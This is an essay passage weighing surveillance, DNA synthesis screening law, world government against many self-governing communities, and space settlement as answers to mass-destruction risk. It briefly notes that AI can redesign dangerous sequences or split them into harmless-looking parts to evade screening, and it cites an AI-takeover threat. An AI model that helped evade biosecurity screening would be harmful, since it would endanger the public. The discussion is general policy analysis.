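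Watching the physical world is also easier than it was when Bostrom wrote in 2019. AI can transcribe speech, describe video and read messages in bulk, so a state with enough cameras and microphones could automate much of the work that secret police once gave to informers. Even in 2019, Bostrom thought that a state making full use of existing technology could protect itself against a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities.

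AI is much less able to tell why somebody is doing something. Anthropic could read the requests of the scientists it blocked in 2026 but still couldn't tell whether their research was legitimate. An AI watching a laboratory bench through a camera would have the same difficulty. The accuracy of any AI monitor is also hard to establish because, as with tests of character, there are too few real plots of mass destruction to try it on. Developers can stage imitation plots, but a monitor that catches those may miss an approach nobody thought to stage.

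### Controlling what a weapon needs

Watching a few essential materials is far less intrusive than watching everyone, and it has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, America's leading designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way of making a crude bomb was so simple he did not want to describe it. A physicist who read the interview then worked out the design himself, but building the bomb would have required plutonium, which nobody knows how to make easily and which states control under the non-proliferation treaty.

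In biology the nearest equivalent is synthetic DNA. A researcher can send a company a genetic sequence and receive the physical molecule. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about misuse to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus. Private groups had developed screening software by the mid-2000s, but its use was voluntary.

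In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that sells synthetic DNA, describes how screening works. The provider checks each order against databases of sequences associated with pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Responsible companies accept the cost and the lost orders, which Gammack complains may go to competitors that skip the checks.

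Screening DNA orders largely avoids the base-rate problem because it applies to transactions, and few people ever buy custom DNA. If providers received 10 million orders a year and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, they would have 10,000 orders to investigate. Most of those customers would only need to show who they were and what the DNA was for.

A careless supplier can undo much of this. The 2030 targets in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy published in June 2026, are for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers and for 90 per cent of providers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (restated in Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80 per cent of providers screened and 90 per cent of those caught dangerous orders, someone who placed such an order with a random provider would be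 caught 72 per cent of the time.

What providers do after catching an order matters as much as the 72 per cent catch rate. If they only refused the order, a buyer who tried four companies at random would have about a 73 per cent chance of getting it filled. If every provider that caught the order reported it and the police followed up, 72 per cent of such buyers would be exposed on the first attempt. The strategy also calls for enough secrecy about the system that a bad actor can't easily tell which providers are lax.

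AI may weaken the checks themselves. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it keeps its function but no longer resembles anything in the databases, or help someone split a design into parts that look harmless separately. Screeners will therefore have to judge what a sequence would do as well as what it looks like.

### What the law requires in late 2026

For years the United States relied on advice. ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* sets out health department guidance that recommends checking orders and customers, including for benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The Biden administration added a screening framework in 2024. The Trump administration dropped it the next year and promised something stronger.

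The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that a federal standards agency has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under approved conditions. After a violation, a researcher's institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

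The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. This leaves a gap for a wealthy sect, which would most likely use its own money, as Aum Shinrikyo did when it paid for its weapons with donations and business income. A later administration could also rewrite the policy, because Congress has not put it into law.

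Bills to cover the whole market are pending in both chambers. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as introduced on 31 August and still in committee. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so sponsors will probably have to start again. The bills have unusual support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, calls for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Most of the cost would fall on DNA suppliers rather than these companies, but major American suppliers have also endorsed a law for the whole market.

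Other countries are at a similar stage. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August 2026 that ministers were considering a law on screening to replace voluntary guidance. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34 per cent, so an American law alone could not close the market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that such a law could reach further without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet its requirements and might then screen everyone. That could work on companies that want the business, but a self-governing community with its own synthesis machines would not need to sell to Americans.

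Bostrom supports controls like these and also suggests licences for amateur biologists, monitoring of staff in some laboratories, and a small number of closely watched DNA providers in place of machines that anyone can buy. He regards these measures as partial and perhaps temporary protection, because they work only while the dangerous technology depends on something scarce. Screening would not stop someone from making a weapon out of household materials.

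### Who would hold the key?

Any system that could stop nearly every plotter could also stop nearly every dissident. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who worries that a government could strictly follow the rules on home cameras for years and then come under the control of people who did not.

The risk that someone abuses a standby system adds up over the years, just as the risk of an attack adds up across many potential attackers. If the chance that somebody would activate it for bad reasons were 0.5 per cent a year, it would be 39 per cent over a century. The biology specialists cited earlier put the risk of an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity at about 0.09 per cent a year, or 9 per cent a century. If tyranny would be as bad as such a pandemic, and the system would prevent every one of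 them, it would be worth building only if the chance of abuse were below 0.09 per cent a year. The case for building it would be far stronger if a technology like easy nukes appeared, because civilization might then last only a few years without the system.

Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might make totalitarianism less likely, by preventing a frightened government from rushing through a worse system in a crisis. He also thinks some added risk of tyranny could be worth accepting. But, as he mentions himself, other governments could copy a careful system's cameras and leave out its safeguards.

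Even a system run honestly could change how people behave. People who think everything they say is on the record may become guarded and conventional, and those with unpopular beliefs would lose their anonymity. That could be a large loss for a society that wants moral reformers. The Underground Railroad, which helped enslaved people escape from the American South, was illegal and depended on secrecy, and a Panopticon in the hands of the slave states would have destroyed it. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and helping people escape from slavery was never one of those. But that limit is a rule about how officials use the cameras, and they can break or change it.

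Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that anybody could use such power on behalf of everyone. They describe Bostrom's proposal as "pervasive planetary surveillance and pre-emptive global micro-policing". They draw on a theory of international relations in which calling something an existential threat is a political act, because it justifies exceptional measures. Those measures have some limit when the threat comes from a known enemy, but measures against risks can spread without limit, because there are endless possible future harms. They expect that a security elite working within today's unequal international order would decide what humanity's interests are, and point out that people have often committed violence in the name of humanity and civilization.

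Ćirković, who dislikes mass surveillance himself, thinks Hobson and Corry misread Bostrom, whose measures grow more severe only in proportion to the threat. But Bostrom says that one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everybody else in an emergency would be enough for his hypothesis, and that its methods need not be fully legitimate. This is very close to what Hobson and Corry fear. Their essay is less helpful about what to do if a weapon like easy nukes did appear, when leaving the problem to ordinary politics could also lead to hundreds of millions of deaths.

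### Would surveillance create more would-be destroyers?

Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which governments add surveillance and policing, and the resulting creeping totalitarianism radicalizes more people. The residual and the danger it poses would then grow, and governments would respond with still more surveillance.

If surveillance creates new plotters, whether it defeats its purpose depends on how effective it is. A system that stops half of all plotters gains nothing if it also doubles their number, while one that stops 99 per cent would have to multiply their number more than a hundredfold to leave the world worse off. In general, a system that stops a share *c* of plotters lets more through than no system would only if it multiplies their number by more than 1/(1 − *c*). The argument is therefore strongest against less effective systems, which are what most governments would build.

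False accusations could drive the circle. If the test in the earlier example accused 8 million innocent people, and one in 1,000 of them came to hate the world enough to want to destroy it, that would add 8,000 would-be destroyers and double the residual. Polite questions about an unusual purchase would presumably make fewer enemies than prison, which is another reason to prefer watching materials and actions.

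Ćirković offers no data on the size of this effect, and Aum Shinrikyo fits only part of the pattern. Fear of a police raid hastened its subway attack, but its members were already making nerve gas, so the fear did not create their wish to attack.

### Limiting what the watchers can see

Better design might meet some of these objections. Nielsen calls the Panopticon an extreme solution and hopes for other ways out, but he asks whether a surveillance system could detect catastrophic plots and still leave people at least as free as they are now. He calls this idea "provably beneficial surveillance", by which he means very strong guarantees, not literal mathematical proof. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens. The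 harm may have been small because these organizations are based in countries that have had courts, a free press and elections, rather than because holding such data is safe.

Nielsen more usefully observes that past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, seldom gave parts of the work to bodies with different motives, and faced no competition. Designers have therefore hardly tried the obvious protections. Bostrom describes one approach, "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. He also imagines sending a suspicious video, with identities removed, to 100 random citizens, and passing it to the authorities only if at least ten think it needs investigating.

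Citizen review would depend on the AI raising few false alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 people per day, 8 million videos a day would each go to 100 viewers, so every person on Earth would have to watch one about every ten days. If the AI raised a hundredth as many false alarms, each person would have to watch one about every three years.

Requiring several permissions also makes policing somewhat less reliable. Suppose that five independent bodies must all approve before police can act, and that each approves a genuine alarm 99 per cent of the time. Only 95 per cent of genuine alarms would get all five approvals, so about 390 of 8,000 plotters would escape for that reason alone. But if each body had a one in ten chance of being controlled by people who wanted to misuse the system, the chance of all five being controlled would be only one in 100,000. Most of that protection would be lost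 if the same party came to appoint all five.

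## Is a world of many self-governing communities more dangerous than a uniform one?

In a world of many self-governing communities, governments can check one another, and no party can easily take over all of them at once. But each community is another chance for people bent on mass destruction to come to power. A uniform world, with one government and one accepted set of values, gives them fewer chances. If they take power there, however, nobody outside is left to stop them.

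A world of many communities also gives plotters more places to hide. Even within Japan, divisions between police forces helped delay the raid on Aum Shinrikyo. Suppose a plot leaves ten clues and police act once they have three. Police who find all ten in one jurisdiction will act, but if the plotters leave one clue in each of ten communities, nobody will act unless the police forces share what they know.

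### The community that refuses

Bostrom considers a biological weapon so powerful that a single malicious use could kill billions. He argues that it would then be unacceptable for even one state to be unable to prevent its use. A state might refuse the necessary surveillance because it values personal freedom or because its constitution protects privacy. He compares such a state, however admirable its other institutions, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

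The refusers in his example mean no harm, but they fail to watch people who might, including any who move there to avoid being watched. Suppose the world is divided into 10,000 communities of 800,000 people each, and one refuses to police its members. At Bostrom's rate of one person in a million, that community has about a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one would-be destroyer. If anyone may settle there, it could attract many of the world's 8,000 would-be destroyers. Such a community is therefore less dangerous if it admits no newcomers.

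Unanimity also gets harder as the number of communities grows. If each one independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of having its safeguards in place at a given time, 200 states will all have them in place 82 per cent of the time. With 10,000 communities, about ten will usually lack them, and all 10,000 will have them in only about one check in 22,000. Bostrom adds that holdouts can delay an agreement for decades, and that by the time one joins, another may have changed its mind. A world of many communities would therefore have to force holdouts to comply or find ways to live safely alongside them.

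Bostrom thinks an effective global institution could compel communities that refuse to comply. Compulsion is easiest to defend when one attack could kill billions. If a weapon kills a million people per use, a single refuser is unlikely to destroy civilization, and neighbours could reasonably prefer border checks to an invasion. The case for compulsion is also weaker before anyone has invented the weapon, because force would certainly harm a peaceful community to prevent harm that might never occur.

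### One point of failure

Bostrom acknowledges that the alternative, a world government, would be a single point of failure. If a sufficiently harmful ideology captured it, political progress might end permanently, because the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. He also mentions possible benefits, such as an end to wars between states, lower military spending and less nationalist hatred.

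Capture by an omnicidal group matters most here. A police raid ended Aum's weapons programme, but a similar group in control of a world government would command the police.

Whether many self-governing communities are more dangerous than one world government depends mainly on how far the harm from one community can spread. Suppose any government has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of falling to a destructive ideology. A world government would have about a 10 per cent chance of falling within a century and a 63 per cent chance within a thousand years. Among 10,000 independent communities, about ten would fall every year. If those ten could harm only their own members, the other 9,990 could take in refugees and perhaps intervene. But if any one of the ten could kill everybody, civilization would probably not survive the first year.

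A uniform world might also make more enemies, because dissenters could not move to a community that suited them better. Ćirković fears that creeping totalitarianism would radicalize people. The known cases give this idea little support, because Aum's leaders and the Palm Springs bomber lived in countries they were free to leave. But nobody has lived under a world government, so there is no direct evidence about how dissenters would react.

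### One ruler or a committee

How a community makes decisions can matter more than how many communities there are. Suppose each leader has a 0.1 per cent chance of belonging to the apocalyptic residual. If a lone ruler controls a civilization-ending weapon, the risk is also 0.1 per cent. If the decision instead needs a majority of five independent leaders, the risk falls to the 1 in 100 million given earlier, because there are ten ways to pick three members and any three have a one in a billion chance of all belonging to the residual.

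Applying both arrangements to the two worlds gives a surprising order:

| Who controls the weapon | Chance that the residual controls it somewhere |
|---|---|
| One ruler for the whole world | 0.1% |
| One committee of five for the whole world | 0.000001% |
| 10,000 communities, each with one ruler | 99.995% |
| 10,000 communities, each with a committee of five | 0.01% |

On these figures, a single world committee is safest, but 10,000 communities governed by committees are ten times safer than a uniform world with one ruler.

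Real leaders are not drawn at random from the population. Someone who wants mass destruction has a special reason to seek an office that controls the means, and people who crave power may be more dangerous than average. If each leader's chance of being bad were 1 per cent instead of 0.1, the lone ruler would be ten times as dangerous. The committee's risk would rise about a thousandfold, to 1 in 100,000, because three members have to be bad at once. Selection can also reduce the danger. Japanese voters rejected all 25 of Aum's candidates in 1990. Careful vetting that cut each leader's chance to 0.01 per cent would cut the committee's risk a thousandfold.

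Leaders are also not independent of one another. They rise through the same parties, choose their own colleagues and persuade each other. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one destructive movement takes over a community and fills all five seats. The committee's risk is then about 1 in 10,000, which is 10,000 times the figure for independent members, and adding more seats would not reduce it if the movement filled those too. If 10,000 communities each faced that chance separately, at least one would probably be taken over. Members can also become destructive together after they take office, as Asahara's inner circle did after joining Aum.

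Time in office also matters, because each new leader might belong to the residual. A community that replaced its sole ruler every four years would have 25 rulers in a century and about a 2.5 per cent chance that at least one belonged to the residual. If each ruled for 25 years, the chance would be 0.4 per cent. But these figures assume that a ruler's character is fixed, and a ruler who changes for the worse after ten years is much harder to remove if the term lasts 25. Committees let a community keep short terms at little extra risk, provided that the members are independent.

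### How many creeds, and how many weapons

The 10,000 communities in the table all have the weapon, but a world can contain many value systems without many armed actors. Today about 200 states have very different religions and constitutions, but only nine have nuclear weapons. If only ten of the 10,000 communities had the means of mass destruction, each under one ruler, the chance that at least one ruler belonged to the residual would fall from near certainty to about 1 per cent, even if the communities' values stayed just as varied.

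Shared values do not make widespread weapons safe. Torres's 500 people with a doomsday button would be just as likely to press it by mistake if they all held the same beliefs.

Advanced AI makes it harder to spread power without spreading weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, warns that rapid AI progress could lead to new weapons of mass destruction and to a takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI. To guard against a takeover, it recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. These measures would help communities remain independent. But an AI system good enough to run a community's laboratories and hospitals may also be good enough to help make a pathogen, so the same measures could increase the danger from the residual.

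Communities could use AI without each owning a copy of the models. A provider would run the models and keep the misuse filters on, and communities could use them for anything else. But the provider could then cut off a community it disliked or quietly steer its decisions. Competition among providers would reduce that power, but each new provider might have lax safeguards.

A similar problem arises if only ten communities are armed. The other 9,990 would keep their ways of life only as long as the ten allowed it, so limiting weapons to a few communities protects variety only if something restrains those few.

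### The smallest common rule

Communities that agree on little else might still accept that nobody may hold the means of mass destruction, that inspectors may check, and that any member may leave. Bostrom's argument supports only narrow powers of this kind, not forcing states to cooperate on matters that could not devastate civilization. For example, he suggests removing the temptation of a nuclear first strike by dismantling all nuclear weapons and inspecting as intrusively as necessary. A global institution might keep an arsenal in case a state tried to rearm.

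The right to leave would also help inspectors, because people who leave can describe what they saw. If a community stopped its members from leaving, that would be an early warning sign. In 1989, six years before the subway attack, Aum killed a member who wanted to leave. But the right is worth little unless other communities have to let people in, so the rule would require every community to accept newcomers as well as let its own members go.

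Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, as Ćirković describes it, imagines limiting technology instead of belief. Its people live in "manifolds", communities built around a chosen culture, such as a medieval village of clockmakers. "Tech locks" restrict each manifold to the technology that suits it, so people in one may cross strains of maize but not splice genes. Ćirković points out that such locks would need a complete map of all technologies, and he urges researchers to start drawing a real one to find dangerous inventions in advance. He doesn't discuss the risk that the map would show would-be destroyers where to look. Whoever controlled the locks would also have power over every manifold.

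A community can accept the rule and still govern itself. Nearly every state has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and admits inspectors to check, yet few people think Norway or Brazil has stopped governing itself as a result. A community that already accepted the terms of Nozick's meta-utopia would be agreeing to little more than inspection.

Inspection, though, burdens some communities much more than others. A farming village without a laboratory would have little to show, while a sect with secret rites would lose a secrecy that matters deeply to it. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a limited set of sites and materials, whereas biological inspectors would have to enter ordinary hospitals and universities. Inspectors looking for dangerous uses of AI might have to read people's private conversations with it.

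Every community would also lose the final say over what counts as a means of mass destruction. Officials could stretch a ban on certain pathogens to cover all gene editing, and later certain books. A short, hard-to-amend list of banned items would guard against this, but it might miss new weapons. Someone would also have to enforce the ban. An enforcer with its own arsenal would again be a single point of failure, even if it had no authority over schools, worship or marriage. Communities could instead enforce the ban jointly, but that would work only if enough of them acted against a violator in time.

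### Would distance keep communities safe?

Communities on one planet share its air, so a pathogen that one of them releases can reach all the others. Many supporters of space travel regard settlements on other worlds as insurance against extinction, but Torres argued in Nautilus in 2018 that settling space could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. In Torres's account, natural selection and self-modification would turn scattered populations into different species with different ideologies. They would struggle to understand one another and might even doubt that the others were conscious. Each would arm itself out of mistrust, and its neighbours would take the weapons as a threat.

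On Earth, a state can break such a cycle by enforcing the law. Torres thinks space is too large for this. A signal to Gliese 581 d, which Torres considers relatively nearby and potentially habitable, would take about 20 years to arrive, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80. Deterrence would also fail, because with billions of possible attackers a victim might never learn whom to punish. Torres also gives an example of the residual, a suicidal cult that turns a particle accelerator into a weapon.

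*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post that reconstructs the argument, notes that the argument shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war and gives little indication of how likely one is. The post also suggests that isolated settlements would have less reason to fight, since people rarely quarrel over resources with neighbours 200 light years away. That is a good reason to expect fewer wars over resources, but an omnicidal settlement could attack without a quarrel. The post mentions Torres's example of colonies committed to extreme negative utilitarianism, which might want to eliminate every creature that can suffer.

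Ćirković answered Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage over attackers who crossed interstellar space, and that anyone who wanted resources could take them from billions of undefended stars. A weapon that destroyed the Milky Way by scattering its stars would have to convert the mass of more than 3,000 suns into energy, and the destruction would take at least ten million years. He can't rule out a virulent creed that spreads by conquest, but he expects broadcasting to be an easier way to spread most creeds.

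His deeper objection is that Torres is really arguing against diversity, which will grow on Earth whether or not anybody leaves. He blames history's greatest evils, including the Holocaust and the purges of Stalin and Mao, on attempts to impose uniformity. This is a strong reason to distrust anyone who promises safety through uniformity. But those regimes arose in a world of many governments, so a diverse world can produce people who want to end its diversity. His points about distance also don't reassure communities on Earth, where he agrees that aggressors could reach their opponents much more easily.

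Even distant settlements would not be fully separate. *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that harmful ideologies and hostile AI could travel between them as information, at the speed of light. It quotes Toby Ord's view that war, tyranny and bad values are somewhat correlated across planets, and that a few dangers would probably affect them all.

A simple calculation shows how the protection and the danger trade off. Suppose each settlement has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying only itself and a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying everyone. Suppose also that survivors resettle any place that fails, so humanity ends only if all the settlements fail in the same century or one of them destroys the rest:

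| Settlements | All destroy themselves | One destroys everyone | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.02% | 1.02% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 63% | 63% |

The first few settlements make humanity much safer, because each is a backup for the others. After that, each new settlement mainly adds another possible destroyer. The safest number of settlements depends on the invented figures, but the total risk must eventually rise as settlements are added if each has any independent chance of destroying all the others.

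*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an essay posted on LessWrong in June 2025, argues that in a galaxy with hundreds of millions of independent star systems, somebody would almost certainly trigger a disaster that could spread without limit eventually. Its examples include self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physics would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The essay considers the most likely motive to be ending suffering on a vast scale.

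This holds only if such a disaster is possible. Vacuum decay can happen only if empty space is "metastable", meaning stable for now but able to collapse into a lower-energy state. *Vacuum Decay* reports a survey of 20 physics experts who put the chance of this at 46 per cent on average. Their estimates were sharply split, with about a third at 10 per cent or less, a third around 50 and a third between 70 and 95. Even if the vacuum is metastable, people may never be able to trigger its decay. *Destroying the universe* describes triggering it with the resources of the solar system as very unlikely, but advises against letting anyone settle space without rules if it is possible at all.

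The LessWrong essay argues that a system of government should be in place before the first ship leaves for another star. The system would need so much knowledge and power that the essay compares it to God and concedes that this has "very authoritarian vibes". The essay also suggests that the system might include a deliberate way to let a galactic disaster happen if it failed to prevent astronomical suffering. A destructive faction would then have a strong reason to seize the system, because it could use that mechanism to cause the disaster.

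One reader replied that humanity would almost certainly create superintelligent AI before it settled other star systems, and that such an AI could keep every settlement under control. The essay's author thinks the first ship might leave before such an AI exists, though a faster ship could probably overtake it. The passengers might then refuse to be governed by an AI, and whoever caught up with them would have to decide whether to use force against people who had done nothing wrong.
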